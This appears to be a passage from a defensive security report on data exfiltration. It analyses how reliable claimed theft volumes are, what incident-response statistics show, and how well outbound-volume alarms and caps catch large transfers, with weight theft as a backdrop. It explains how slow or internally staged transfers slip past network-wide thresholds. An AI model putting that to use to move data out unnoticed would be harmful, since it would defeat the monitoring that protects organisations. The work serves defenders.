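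Companies could also give each programmer access to less code, but this could delay security fixes. A developer who commented on Krebs on Security's April article wrote that he might need to search the whole company's code for uses of an insecure function before removing it. If he had to ask every department for permission, the function would stay in use for longer. Another reader replied that supervisors could run the search for him, and that no single developer should have access to everything. Supervisors could probably handle occasional searches, but the process would be slow if many developers needed them every day.

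Weights are usually much larger than source code. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 TB, about 54 times the size of the unpacked Microsoft files. Code also compresses better than weights, and the Microsoft archive was a quarter of its unpacked size. Interrupting a download may protect weights better than code, because a thief can still search 45% of a program's code for passwords or flaws, but the same share of a model's weights probably wouldn't run as a useful model.

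### Source code thefts since Lapsus$

Lapsus$ told its victims what it had done, often within days. The spies behind the BRICKSTORM campaign, who also used valid passwords to download source code, went undetected for more than a year on average. That average includes any victims that lost no code, so the figure for source code thefts alone could be different. The campaign is still a reason to doubt that companies had become good at noticing such thefts by 2025.

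## How far reported data volumes can be trusted

Lapsus$ published all of the 190 GB it claimed to have taken from Samsung, but only about 150 GB of the terabyte it claimed from Nvidia. A group's record in one case is therefore a poor guide to its honesty in the next. Victims often lack the logs to correct a false figure, and reporters and people who compile lists of breaches also make mistakes.

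### Why thieves exaggerate

An extortionist who claims to have more data can demand more money, and a victim without logs can't disprove the claim. Outsiders rarely see all the stolen data, so they are unlikely to catch an exaggeration. Sony's hackers published about 0.25% of the 100 TB they claimed to have taken.

A genuine sample can make a claimed total look better supported than it is. In May 2020 the extortion group ShinyHunters claimed to have taken more than 500 GB of source code from Microsoft's private GitHub account, and it published about 1 GB. Some security experts doubted the group until they examined the code and found it genuine. The sample was good evidence that the group had got into the account, but the only evidence for at least 99% of the claimed volume was still the group's own claim.

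Some claims are made up. The FBI warned in a May 2026 advisory that ShinyHunters may claim to have embarrassing photographs or videos of victims "which frequently do not exist", according to Tucker (2026), in *FBI arrests suspect in ShinyHunters hack of the bureau's jobs portal*. The group disputed the advisory and blamed the harassment it described on less skilled criminals who had used the group's name. If that is true, a claim made under a well-known group's name may not come from that group.

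Thieves can also get a total wrong by mistake. They may add up all the files they could see instead of only the ones they copied, or measure the files after unpacking them. Unpacking roughly quadrupled the size of the Microsoft archive that Lapsus$ published.

### What victims can confirm

Victims' early estimates tend to be too low. Capita's first count of the people affected, for example, was more than 2 million short. A victim without logs may have to give a wide range, as the CIA did for Vault 7.

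In November 2026 FinCEN, the US Treasury bureau that collects reports on suspected money laundering, disclosed an intrusion into some of its systems. Rees's *Data Breach Tracker*, a list kept by a training company, reports that FinCEN's investigators had seen no evidence of a breach of the databases that hold those reports. The investigators could have missed a breach if they did not have logs of every query to the databases.

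People also report access to data as theft. In June 2026 ShinyHunters claimed to have stolen data from more than 100 organisations through PeopleSoft, Oracle's software for payroll, personnel and student records, according to RH-ISAC's *Oracle PeopleSoft Data Theft Claimed by ShinyHunters* (2026). Google and Mandiant also counted more than 100 organisations, but concluded only that the group had potentially accessed their systems between 27 May and 9 June, as Spitalniak reported in *Colleges hit in cyberattack by group behind Canvas breach, Google says* (2026). An intruder can enter a system without copying anything, so anyone who lists all of these organisations as victims of theft is relying on the group's claim, even if the number seems to come from Google.

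The Pentagon had a similar case that year. A small number of unauthorised users reached a server with unencrypted files on just over 3 million people between October 2025 and 16 July 2026, according to YAC News' *FBI and Pentagon Staff Records Exposed in Breaches Disclosed Days Apart* (2026). YAC News is a little-known outlet, but it quotes a defence official's statement, which describes "unauthorized access" and doesn't mention copying. At a kilobyte per person, the files would total about 3 GB and take four minutes to download at 100 Mbit/s, so one visit would have been enough to copy everything. It is also possible that nobody copied anything in the nine months. The figures of 3 million people and nine months therefore measure exposure rather than theft.

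### Files, records and people

On 14 June 2026 ShinyHunters claimed to have taken more than 297 GB from the Council of Europe. According to TechNadu's *ShinyHunters Claims 297 GB Council of Europe Data Breach*, the group said the data contained about 429,000 files, including about 409,000 payslips belonging to just over 10,000 staff. Counting each payslip as a separate person would overstate the number of victims by a factor of about 40.

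The claim is at least internally consistent. Forty-one payslips per person would cover about three and a half years of monthly pay. The files would average about 690 kilobytes, which is large for a payslip, but the other 20,000 or so files could account for that. If the payslips averaged 100 kilobytes, the rest would average about 13 megabytes, a believable size for long scanned documents. A thief could invent consistent numbers, though, and nobody had independently confirmed the claim when TechNadu reported it.

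Lists of confirmed breaches contain such confusions too. Rees reports that a theft from KEPCO, South Korea's state-owned electricity company, affected about 1.5 million people, including 442,934 "KEPCO employees", but KEPCO employs only about 23,000 people. The data came partly from a system for managing suppliers, so most of the 442,934 are probably suppliers' staff. The system may also have held several records for the same person, and Rees counts them as "records" elsewhere in the same entry. KEPCO confirmed the theft, but the number of people is less certain than such a precise figure implies.

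Outsiders can count more reliably once the data is public. Have I Been Pwned, a service that tells people whether their email address has appeared in a leak, found 137,123 unique addresses in data that ShinyHunters published from the school software company Infinite Campus, according to TechNadu's *Weekly Cybersecurity Roundup*. Anyone with the files can repeat the count, but it includes people with two addresses twice and misses anyone listed without an email address.

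Confusing bits with bytes can make an impossible claim seem plausible. A 100 Mbit/s line carries about 1.1 TB a day, but someone who misreads its speed as 100 megabytes per second will calculate 8.6 TB. The 85 GB in one account of the C-17 theft may also come from confusing units.

### How a claim becomes a headline

On 22 September 2026 ShinyHunters said it had broken into FBIjobs.gov, the FBI's recruitment site, and taken data on almost all of the bureau's agents and on job applicants. The group claimed that day to have "more than 2 terabytes", according to *FBI investigating claims that a major cybercrime group stole sensitive personnel data* (Sabin, 2026). By the next day the figure was two to three terabytes, according to *Exclusive-Hacked FBI data has sensitive information about employees’ intelligence roles* (Satter and Vicens, 2026).

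*ShinyHunters Taunts FBI With Claimed 3TB Data Theft Of Agent Records* (Leong, 2026), also published on 23 September, gives a range of 2 to 3 TB in the text but only the upper figure in the headline. The photo caption says "up to 3 TB of employee data stolen" without mentioning that this was a claim. Many people read only headlines and captions, so they will probably remember the number this way.

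All three articles rely on the same group, a biased source, for the amount of data taken. Other articles that repeat the group's figure don't independently confirm it.

### Five questions to ask about a figure

1. Who measured it? A forensic team or an internet provider is a better source than a thief, and a reporter is only as good as the person who supplied the number.
2. What did they measure? It could be traffic, files on a disk, unpacked archives, database records or everything the thief could have reached.
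3. Over what period did the data leave? The dwell time gives only an upper limit.
4. Could the victim's connection have carried it? This means dividing the volume by the window and comparing the result with the speed of the line. A rate above the line's capacity disproves the claim, whereas a possible rate proves very little.
5. What did anyone publish or confirm later? Published files give a minimum. An official statement may confirm the break-in without confirming the size.

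The FBI claim is a good one to test because parts of it are clearly true.

### The FBI claim, tested

Only the thieves have given a size for the FBI theft. Unusually, they demanded a retraction of the May advisory instead of money. The advisory had accused them of sometimes exaggerating, so they had some reason to be accurate this time. But they later called the hack a "marketing campaign" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *ShinyHunters says it won’t publish FBI data*), which also gave them a reason to exaggerate. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, told Satter and Vicens that the thieves were "really trying to scare the hell out of the FBI" and cautioned against drawing conclusions about what they hold.

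The range is a little odd, because anyone who has the files can look up their total size. The group may have kept them in several places, or some may have been compressed.

It is also unclear what the group measured. It gave reporters a spreadsheet of 5,000 lines. At a kilobyte per line, that would be 5 MB, or 1/400,000 of 2 TB. Reuters checked the details of more than 22 people in the spreadsheet against credit records and earlier leaks, and matched the careers or job titles of eight people to public sources. The news site 404 Media confirmed details of other current staff, including senior officials, according to Leong. These checks make it very likely that the group has real FBI personnel data, but they covered only a small part of the sample.

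Whether 2 TB is plausible depends on the kind of files. Suppose the group has data on 500,000 employees and applicants. If it has only one spreadsheet line for each, the total is about 500 MB, and the claim is 4,000 times too high. If it has scanned forms and medical reports, 2 TB would be 4 MB per person, which is only a few scanned pages. *ShinyHunters hackers say they stole psychiatric and medical records of FBI staff* (2026) reports that the group told Reuters it had vetting and medical files, and that it sent a few reporters some medical records, including a mental health evaluation. So the group has at least some of these larger files, though nobody outside it has shown how many.

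How long the transfer took is unknown because the FBI hasn't published any dates for the intrusion. The group says it got in through PeopleSoft, and Google and Mandiant date the start of its PeopleSoft attacks to 27 May. If it reached the FBI no earlier than that, it had at most 118 days before its announcement. Taking 3 TB over that whole period would require an average of about 2.4 Mbit/s, and taking it in one day would require 278 Mbit/s. A server in a data centre could send data at either speed, so the claim is technically feasible, but this makes it only slightly more credible.

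The FBI confirmed more over time, but none of the statements cited here gives a volume of data or a number of people. At first the bureau said only that it was "aware of claims" and was investigating. By 6 October its cyber chief, Brett Leatherman, had attributed the incident to a contractor who failed to install "a security patch explicitly issued to secure the platform", according to Kanchwala's *Accenture Contractor Removed By FBI After Oracle PeopleSoft Breach Exposed Employee Data*. On 9 October the FBI's director, Kash Patel, said the breach had occurred on a platform run by an outside vendor. The bureau declined to comment on the medical records. DiMolfetta's *FBI removes Accenture contractor after missed security patch led to breach* (2026) still reported only that the intrusion "may have exposed" sensitive information about employees.

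Leatherman's account also conflicts with ShinyHunters' claim to Sabin that it had used a zero-day, a flaw for which no patch exists yet. Both accounts could be partly true if the group found the flaw before Oracle fixed it and used it on the FBI afterwards. The FBI also has a reason to blame a contractor. Still, if the group overstated how hard the break-in was, it may also have overstated how much it took.

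The volume can't be measured from published files because only samples have been published. The group said it never intended to publish the data, according to *ShinyHunters Defiant After FBI Calls on Members to Come Forward* (Arghire, 2026). The best remaining chance of a measured figure is a seized copy. Three arrests were public by 9 October, according to *FBI Arrests Another ShinyHunters Suspect Reportedly Involved in Its Jobs Portal Hack* (The Hacker News, 2026), and a suspect's computer might hold the data. Until a copy is measured, the case belongs in a table as a confirmed breach with some genuine personnel records and a claimed volume of 2 to 3 TB, and it shouldn't be used to calculate how fast thieves take data.

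### Thefts missing from the record

Rees lists only confirmed incidents, 267 of them between January 2025 and late November 2026. This excludes hoaxes, but also real thefts that the victim never acknowledged. The list classes only ten incidents as espionage and two as insider thefts. Spies and insiders may well have committed more thefts than that, since they often have no reason to tell the victim.

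Confirmed incidents also tend to lack a stated volume. None of the six newest entries on Rees's list in late November included a volume in bytes, and four included no number of people affected. Extortionists, however, often announce a volume, so a collection limited to thefts with a stated volume will contain many thieves' claims, and its average will probably be too high. Counting only the data that thieves published would make the average too low for those who held some back.

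Undiscovered thefts are a harder problem, because nobody can work out their number from the discovered ones without knowing how likely discovery was. Suppose that extortionists and spies each commit 100 thefts, and that victims discover 90 of the extortionists' thefts and 10 of the spies'. The record would then contain 100 thefts, 90% of them by extortionists, although spies committed half of the total. If spies had instead committed 1,000 thefts and victims had discovered 1% of them, the record would be the same.

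Late discoveries show that the record is incomplete. A list of thefts from European governments compiled in 2025 would have left out the one in Bulgaria, which had been going on since 2021. Counts for recent years will always be too low at first, particularly for espionage. Recorded dwell times are probably too short for the same reason.

The record includes only thefts that somebody eventually discovered, so it can't show what share go unnoticed, and it probably makes discovery look more likely than it is. It is also likely to be missing cases where monitoring worked, which biases it in the other direction. If an alarm cuts off a transfer after the first gigabyte, the company may have nothing it must disclose, and the attempt may never become public. Nobody knows how many such cases there are.

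## What incident-response statistics show about speed and discovery

Thieves took two hours to steal data from Colonial Pipeline, while APT1's largest theft took ten months, so a few selected cases can make data theft look fast or slow. Security companies that investigate hundreds of break-ins a year publish medians across all their cases, though these cover only the organisations that hire such companies.

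### Four collections of cases

Mandiant bases its 2026 figures on more than 500,000 hours spent investigating targeted attacks during 2025. Palo Alto Networks' *Global Incident Response Report 2026* covers more than 750 cases that its Unit 42 team handled between October 2024 and September 2025. In each case, the victim's security staff had decided they needed outside help.

Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) covers 661 cases from November 2024 to October 2025, which Sophos chose because they had enough detail to analyse. Of these, 69% came from customers who pay Sophos to monitor their networks continuously, and the rest came from organisations that called in its incident-response team. Organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees made up 84% of the cases.

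Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) is much larger, with more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries. Verizon pools anonymised records for the same 12 months as Sophos from almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, forensic firms and insurers. Verizon often lacks details of individual incidents, and the report's key findings don't include a dwell time or a time to exfiltration, but they do show that 48% of breaches involved ransomware.

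The other three companies give these medians. A dash marks a figure that isn't among a company's main findings.

| Source | Clients | Median dwell time | Median time from break-in to theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | Victims of targeted attacks | 14 days | – |
| Palo Alto Networks | From under 50 staff to over 100,000 | – | 2 days |
| Sophos | Mostly under 1,000 staff | 3 days | 3.3 days |

Palo Alto Networks' figure of 2 days and Mandiant's figure of 14 come from different sets of clients, so the 12-day difference between them does not measure how late victims discover a theft.

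### Why dwell times fell

A press summary of *M-Trends 2026* gives Mandiant's median dwell time for 2015 as 146 days. By 2022 it was 16 days, according to Splunk's *Ransomware in 2026*, and by 2024 it was 11. This drop may not mean that companies now catch thieves more than ten times faster than they did in 2015.

A ransomware gang reveals itself when it encrypts the victim's files, so an increase in ransomware attacks lowers the median dwell time even if nobody gets better at finding intruders. Suppose that spies always go unnoticed for 120 days and ransomware gangs for 5. In a year with 60 spying cases and 40 ransomware cases, the median is 120 days. If ransomware cases then double to 80 and spying cases stay at 60, the median drops to 5 days, although the spies still go unnoticed for just as long.

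A change in the mix of cases can also raise the median dwell time. Mandiant's median rose from 11 days in 2024 to 14 in 2025, and the company mainly blames long-term espionage and North Koreans who get remote IT jobs under false identities. Both kinds of case had a median of 122 days. Espionage groups rose from 8% to 16% of the groups that Mandiant observed, while groups seeking money fell from 55% to 41%. The median rose even though the share of victims who found the intrusion themselves increased from 43% to 52% over the same year.

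Ransomware makes much less difference to Sophos's figures. Among organisations that called in its incident-response team, the median dwell time was 5 days for all cases and 6 days for those without ransomware. Spies probably have little interest in most of these small organisations. The 6-day figure also includes email fraud, which victims may notice quickly when money goes missing.

Some of the fall since 2015 is probably a real improvement. Sophos credits faster detection by defenders, and Splunk credits better tools. Both companies sell such tools, though, and neither separates the improvement from the effect of changes in the kinds of attack.

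### How soon thieves take the data

Medians of two days in Palo Alto Networks' cases and 78.83 hours in Sophos's suggest that a typical thief takes data within a few days of getting in. Intruders in the Sophos cases first tried to reach Active Directory, which manages logins on a Windows network, after a median of 3.4 hours. A typical victim therefore seems to have had about three days between that attempt and the theft, though subtracting one median from another gives only a rough estimate. An alarm on suspicious logins during that time could have prevented the theft, which an alarm on outgoing data could only have limited.

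The fastest thefts get most of the publicity. Palo Alto Networks announced its findings in *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026), which says that attackers in "the fastest cases" needed 72 minutes to reach the data theft, "4X faster than last year". That figure is the first quartile, meaning that a quarter of the thefts took 72 minutes or less. In 2024 the first quartile was 285 minutes.

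The first quartile of time from break-in to theft fell by three and a half hours, from 285 minutes in 2024 to 72 minutes in 2025, but the share of thefts that happened within 72 minutes rose by at most six percentage points. In 2024, 19% of thefts happened within an hour, compared with 22% in 2025. The quartile moved so far because only about 6% of the 2024 thefts happened between one hour and 285 minutes after the break-in, so a small increase in fast thefts was enough to shift it.

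The typical theft may not have sped up since 2023. Palo Alto Networks' *The Ransomware Speed Crisis* reports that the time to exfiltration fell from nine days in 2021 to two days in 2023, and it was still two days in the 2026 figures. But the older figure is labelled a mean and the newer one a median, so the two may not be comparable.

The same article says that some attacks, including the theft of data, take as little as 25 minutes. In its 2026 report, Palo Alto Networks gives 25 minutes as the time for an AI-assisted attack simulated by its own staff. If the article's figure comes from that simulation, the article has presented a simulated attack as a real one.

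Mandiant's figure of 22 seconds is the median time between one group breaking in and a second group gaining access, down from more than eight hours in 2022. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, explains that the first group increasingly installs the second group's preferred malware during the break-in. The second group can then start whenever it likes, so the figure does not measure how soon attackers steal data.

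The companies disagree about how much AI has contributed. Palo Alto Networks presents the faster thefts as a result of attackers' use of AI. In its year of cases, Sophos verified only one use of generative AI by an attacker, a deepfake video that the target promptly reported. That count is a minimum, since attackers can use AI on their own computers, where investigators can't see it. Mandiant found malware that queried language models during attacks but still attributed the vast majority of successful intrusions to ordinary human and technical failures.

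These cases all date from December 2025 or earlier. Verizon noted that AI's role in finding and exploiting software flaws was growing in early 2026, after its data ended. The medians are therefore a poor guide to how fast thieves with current AI models can work.

### From theft to discovery

Sophos reports a median of 1.87 hours between the theft of data and the detection of the attack. The figure in the previous edition was 2.7 hours (Sophos, 2025), but it covered only three types of attack, so the 50-minute improvement may partly reflect a different set of cases.

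The typical victim noticed the attack 1.87 hours after data had started to leave, far sooner than at OPM, where months passed. At 100 Mbit/s, a thief can send about 84 GB in that time.

Ransomware and continuous monitoring probably each explain part of the short gap. Ransomware gangs often encrypt files soon after copying them, as they did at Capita. The median can also include only thefts whose date is known, and victims with logs good enough to show that date are probably quicker than most to notice an intruder.

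Sophos found that 79% of thefts happened outside business hours, which it defines as 8am to 6pm on weekdays. This suggests only a modest preference for nights and weekends, because business hours make up 50 of the 168 hours in a week, and 70% of thefts would fall outside them if thieves struck at random times. Gangs seem to time the encryption more carefully, since they launched 88% of ransomware outside business hours.

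### Who finds the intruder

The share of victims who find an intrusion themselves also depends on the mix of cases. Mandiant gives separate figures for ransomware, but those for all other attacks have to be calculated. Attackers were the first to tell the victim in 44% of ransomware cases and 14% of all cases. Ransomware can therefore make up at most about 32% of the total, because with a larger share, those ransomware cases alone would exceed the 14%. The ranges in the last column cover ransomware shares from zero to 32%.

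| Who first alerted the victim | All cases | Ransomware | All other cases, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| The victim's own staff or systems | 52% | 41% | 52% to 57% |
| An outside party | 34% | 15% | 34% to 43% |
| The attacker | 14% | 44% | 0% to 14% |

Ransomware cases make dwell times look shorter and self-discovery look slightly less common. When those cases are excluded, a little over half of victims found the intruder themselves, and at least a third learned of the intrusion from an outsider.

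Extortionists may be getting harder to notice. The share of Palo Alto Networks' extortion cases that involved encryption fell from 92% in 2024 to 78% in 2025. A gang that only steals data can choose when to contact the victim, as the thieves who targeted Snowflake's customers did. If more gangs work this way, dwell times could rise again even if victims' defences stay the same.

As far as investigators can tell, some thieves never contact their victims. Sophos classed 12.7% of its cases as data exfiltration, the highest share since its reports began in 2021, and couldn't attribute 84% of these to a known group. Some were probably failed ransomware attacks, and some victims may have received a demand without telling the investigators. But Sophos says its investigators often see thieves enter a network quietly, take data and leave without identifying themselves.

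### Which cases the companies see

Like the wider record of thefts, these collections probably lack many intrusions that victims caught early, and they lack all those that nobody discovered, so the medians could be too high or too low. The services a company sells also affect which cases it sees. Sophos recorded a fourfold increase in attempts to take over business email accounts, but it suspects that the cause was its new service, which let customers hire its investigators by the hour and so afford to have smaller incidents checked. The increase may not reflect any change in criminals' behaviour.

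Companies also choose which cases to analyse. Sophos left out incidents that it couldn't clarify or that might identify a client. Intrusions that lasted long enough for the logs to expire are probably among the hardest to clarify, so leaving them out would shorten the median. Palo Alto Networks emphasised cases that reveal emerging trends, which sometimes meant using a small part of its data. The company also warns that its clients are increasingly large organisations with well-developed security.

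All three companies also sell products or services that their findings could help promote. The median dwell time was 2 days for the customers that Sophos monitors and 5 days for the organisations that called its incident-response team. Sophos's field security chief, John Shier, said the previous edition "confirms that organizations with proactive monitoring detect attacks faster". Monitoring probably helps, but the comparison exaggerates the benefit if the monitoring team also handles minor intrusions that other organisations would deal with themselves or never notice.

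### The missing volumes

None of the four companies includes a typical volume of stolen data among its main findings, so we can't calculate an average transfer rate from their figures. The figures also don't show how much the quickest thieves took. A theft that begins 72 minutes after the break-in could involve a few passwords or several terabytes.

Missing logs are probably one reason. A firewall's log can show how much data left and where it went, but Sophos found that some firewalls keep logs for only seven days by default, and some for only 24 hours. Log retention problems among victims doubled in a year. If a firewall keeps seven days of logs and the victim finds the intruder after 14 days, Mandiant's median, the record of the first week is already gone.

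Without logs, investigators may not know whether data was stolen. Sophos confirmed that data had left in 49.8% of its ransomware cases and thought it might have left in another 4.2%. Missing firewall logs contributed to most of the uncertainty. Palo Alto Networks found data theft in 57% of its extortion cases. The remaining cases probably include some victims who lost data but had no record of it leaving.

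## Whether outbound-traffic monitoring catches large transfers

Outbound-volume monitoring reads traffic records automatically, so an unusual transfer can raise an alarm on the day it happens, before any logs expire.

### From a flow record to a decision

Most volume monitoring starts with flow records. A router or firewall writes one for each connection, listing the two addresses, the times and the number of bytes sent. Flow records leave out the contents, so they still work when the traffic is encrypted, whereas Equifax's inspection device could not inspect encrypted traffic after its certificate expired.

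The monitoring software adds up the outbound bytes for each machine, account or network over a fixed period, such as an hour or a day. It uses several weeks of totals to calculate a baseline, which consists of the average and a measure of variation. This measure is usually the standard deviation, which is roughly how far a typical total falls from the average. An administrator sets a threshold, often three standard deviations above the average, and the software raises an alarm when a total exceeds it. Somebody then has to identify the traffic and decide whether to cut the connection.

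A cap is a fixed limit on how much data can leave. The equipment automatically slows or blocks anything above the limit, so a cap restricts a theft even if nobody notices it, whereas an alarm only informs people. *A Simple Data Exfiltration Game* (2025), a mathematical model of a thief and a defender, treats the two as the same because any alert in the model stops the transfer at once. In reality, according to the paper, staff might assume that many alerts were false and ignore them, giving the thief more time.

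### Measuring a network and measuring a server

Suppose a hypothetical company's network sends an average of 20 TB a day, with a standard deviation of 2 TB, and a thief takes 1 TB in one day. The theft adds half a standard deviation to that day's traffic. An alarm set at three standard deviations above the average goes off at 26 TB. If the daily totals follow a bell curve, the total on the day of the theft has about a 0.6% chance of reaching that level. If the thief spreads the terabyte over 30 days, it adds 33 GB a day, or a sixtieth of a standard deviation.

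Lowering the threshold to 21 TB would give the one-day theft an even chance of setting off the alarm, but 31% of ordinary days would set it off too, causing more than 110 false alarms a year. Adding up a month's traffic barely helps detect the slower theft. Assuming each day's traffic is independent, the monthly total would have a standard deviation of about 11 TB, and an extra terabyte would be less than a tenth of that.

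Now suppose the monitor measures only the server that holds the data, which normally sends 5 GB a day with a standard deviation of 1 GB. During the one-day theft, it sends 1,005 GB, about 200 times its usual amount. Even during the 30-day theft, it sends 38 GB a day, nearly eight times as much as usual.

| What the monitor measures | Normal day | Standard deviation | 1 TB taken in one day | 1 TB taken over 30 days |
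|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole network | 20 TB | 2 TB | 0.5 standard deviations | 0.02 standard deviations a day |
| One server | 5 GB | 1 GB | 1,000 standard deviations | 33 standard deviations a day |

Both rows describe the same two thefts. An alarm on the server would catch either theft on the first day, while an alarm on the whole network would probably miss both. The server's monitor also has to count data sent to the company's other machines, since thieves often copy data to another machine on the network before sending it out.

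Measuring every machine separately produces more false alarms. With the alarm threshold set at three standard deviations, one machine whose traffic follows a bell curve would raise a false alarm about once every two years, but 10,000 such machines would raise 13 or 14 a day. The real number would probably be higher, because network traffic tends to have more extreme days than a bell curve predicts.

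Marchetti, Pierazzi and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of high volumes of network traffic for Advanced Persistent Threat detection*, ranked machines from most to least suspicious instead of using a fixed threshold. They tried this on a network of about 10,000 machines and found it feasible and effective. Analysts can work down the list as far as they have time for. Some machines will rank highest even when nobody is stealing data, so an analyst still has to judge whether their activity is malicious.

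### Nightly backups

Backups can make an alarm unreliable if its baseline ignores the time of day. Suppose a server sends 1,000 GB during a one-hour backup every night and 1 GB in each of the other 23 hours. Its hourly average is about 43 GB and its standard deviation is about 200 GB, so an alarm set three standard deviations above the average goes off at about 640 GB. It would go off during every backup and miss a theft of 500 GB at noon. A separate baseline for each hour of the day would solve both problems.

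*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) compared the two kinds of baseline in a simulated cloud company. The simulated thefts were bulk reads from two databases and sudden increases in the amount of data copied over the company's internal network. Without volume baselines, no combination of detectors that produced a workable number of alerts found any of these thefts. A more sensitive detector found 40% of the bulk reads from one database and 20% from the other, but it raised 14,000 false alarms a day.

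Flat baselines, which ignore the time of day, detected 2 of the 14 increases in internal copying, and all 10 of their false alarms came from backups. In harder simulations, where normal behaviour drifted over two days, hourly baselines detected 17 of 27 thefts and flat ones detected 14. Adding the hourly baselines to the paper's recommended detectors raised the share of attacks detected from 61% to 69%, while false alarms stayed at about 17 a day.

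Even the hourly baselines missed over a third of the thefts in the harder simulations, and a real network may be less predictable than a simulated one. But the improvement came from a simple count of bytes or database rows, and the paper concludes that the detectors had been missing a baseline rather than a new technique.

### Too many alarms

A volume alarm usually goes to a security operations centre, the team that watches for attacks, along with every other kind of alert. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites measurements by Yang and colleagues, who observed between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day at one such centre. Only 0.01% of them, or between 2 and 13 a day, were true attacks. Another 49% correctly identified the activity they were meant to find, but that activity had a legitimate business reason. Many volume alarms would probably fall into this group, because the software can correctly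 detect that a server sent 500 GB without having any record that someone requested the transfer.

False alarms outnumber real ones mainly because thefts are rare. *Detecting Data Exfiltration through I2P Anonymity Networks* (2026) tested software that looks for data theft in traffic on I2P, a network that hides who is communicating with whom. The software detected 2,339 of 2,519 theft attempts (93%) and wrongly flagged 12.6% of ordinary browsing sessions (150 sessions). About 94% of its alarms were correct, but the test data contained roughly two thefts for every ordinary session. If only one session in a thousand were a theft, the same error rates would produce about 135 false alarms for each theft detected.

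The I2P experiment also counted all file transfers and peer-to-peer sharing as theft, so it measured how well software can recognise a type of traffic rather than whether it can tell theft from legitimate transfers.

Monitoring a narrower kind of traffic can produce far fewer false alarms. *Detection of Malicious and Low Throughput Data Exfiltration Over the DNS Protocol* (2017) describes a detector for data hidden in DNS requests, the lookups that Home Depot's thieves used. After two days of use, it wrongly flagged at most one new domain a day. Those domains belonged to services that did exchange data through DNS, so a company could approve each one to prevent repeat alarms. Ordinary web traffic is harder to monitor this way because so many programs upload files for legitimate reasons.

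A cap would work even at a company that responds to alerts as slowly as Capita did. If the server in the example had a cap of 10 GB a day, twice its normal traffic, a thief could take only about 5 GB a day and would need about 200 days to take 1 TB. A cap on the whole network would be much less effective. It would have to be about 26 TB a day to allow for the company's busiest days, which would leave room for a 6 TB theft on an average day.

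### Simulated thefts

Picus Security sells software that customers use to run harmless imitations of attacks on their own systems. Its results for the first half of 2026 cover more than 338 million simulations. Defences blocked only 7% of the simulated data thefts, according to *Picus report finds gaps in post-compromise defence* (Mitchell, 2026). Customers' systems logged 58% of simulated attacks of all kinds but raised an alert for only 14%.

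So at least three-quarters of the logged attacks produced no alert. *Picus Blue Report Reveals Persistent Detection Gaps* (Underhill, 2026) reports that 49% of the faults in detection rules, the largest group, concerned how the rules performed, and 41% concerned log collection. Companies often had a record of an attack, but their rules did not trigger an alert.

Defences blocked only a small share of simulated data thefts in every edition of Picus Security's report. The share fell from 18% in 2023 to 9% in 2024, according to Picus Security's *Blue Report 2024* (2024), and to 3% in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Weak alerting and slipping prevention raise risk levels for CISOs*.

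SafeBreach's *2026 State of the Breach Report* (2026) gives a very different figure for 2025. It found that data-loss-prevention tools, which look for sensitive content in outgoing files, blocked about 70% of the simulated actions in their category. The companies have different customers and run different tests, but much of the gap may come from how they classify attacks. In Picus's own 2024 results, for example, defences blocked 9% of data theft when Picus grouped its simulations by type of attack, but 31% when it grouped them by MITRE ATT&CK's categories.

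Neither company's figure measures volume alarms well. Picus Security's *Data Loss Prevention (DLP) Testing* describes files containing material such as personal data, card numbers and source code, which test whether a tool recognises sensitive content. A small file of fake card numbers shouldn't set off a volume alarm, so a company with an excellent alarm could still score badly. The 14% alert rate is more relevant, because a volume alarm also depends on working rules and complete logs, but that rate covers every kind of attack.

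### SK Telecom's 9.82 GB

In April 2025 the South Korean mobile operator SK Telecom reported a theft of SIM card data that affected about 25 million customers. The government concluded in its final findings that 9.82 GB of data, containing nearly 27 million records, had been stolen, according to MLex's *South Korea holds SK Telecom liable for massive USIM data leak* (2025). That is about 364 bytes per record, and sending all of it would take 13 minutes at 100 Mbit/s.

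A transfer of 9.82 GB would be about half a percent of one standard deviation on the illustrative 20 TB network, but nearly ten standard deviations on the server that normally sends 5 GB a day. SK Telecom's actual traffic may have been quite different, but a theft this small would probably be detectable only by a monitor close to the database.

South Korea's government inspected all 42,605 of SK Telecom's servers and found malware on 28, according to Lokmat Times' *SK Telecom to be fined for late data breach report*. The country's privacy regulator found that the company had let its management servers connect to the subscriber database unnecessarily, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Plenary Session Held on the 27th to Announce Investigation Results*. The hackers could use those servers to reach the database from the internet and send the data out. SK Telecom also had an intrusion detection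 system but didn't monitor its logs of abnormal activity, and a better detector wouldn't have fixed that failure.

The 9.82 GB figure may not be the full loss. Officials found no sign that 290,000 phone serial numbers on another system had leaked, but that finding covers only "the period covered by log records", according to Daum's *SKT ordered to waive termination fees over data breach*. MLex reports that SK Telecom had also broken a government order to preserve forensic data.

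### The French tax data

On 12 August 2026 a hacker using the name Zerobytes announced on a forum that they had stolen data from France's tax administration, the DGFIP. The data covered nearly 353,000 individuals and 252,000 businesses. According to the *Rapport d'incident* (2026) by ANSSI, France's national cybersecurity agency, the data had left the DGFIP seven weeks earlier. Neither the DGFIP's monitoring nor ANSSI's had detected the theft.

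After compromising systems at the education ministry, the hacker used stolen staff passwords and got in through the network that connects French ministries. The DGFIP's security team wasn't monitoring the portal that the hacker used to take the data. The team learned that someone had compromised an account involved in sessions on 23 and 24 June. It reset the password and checked the account's activity on a different portal, but missed the theft.

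ANSSI lists several warning signs that no system had combined: logins at night, abnormal volumes, malicious internet addresses and large-scale automated copying. Each sign alone can have an innocent explanation, such as an employee working late or exporting a long list. An account that does both from a known malicious address is much more suspicious, so combining the signs could have caught the theft without adding many false alarms.

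The "abnormal volumes" were probably unusual for a member of staff but not for a ministry's internet connection. At a kilobyte per record, 605,000 records would come to about 600 MB, which takes less than a minute to send at 100 Mbit/s. Counting how many taxpayers each account looked up would probably have been a better way to detect the theft than counting bytes.

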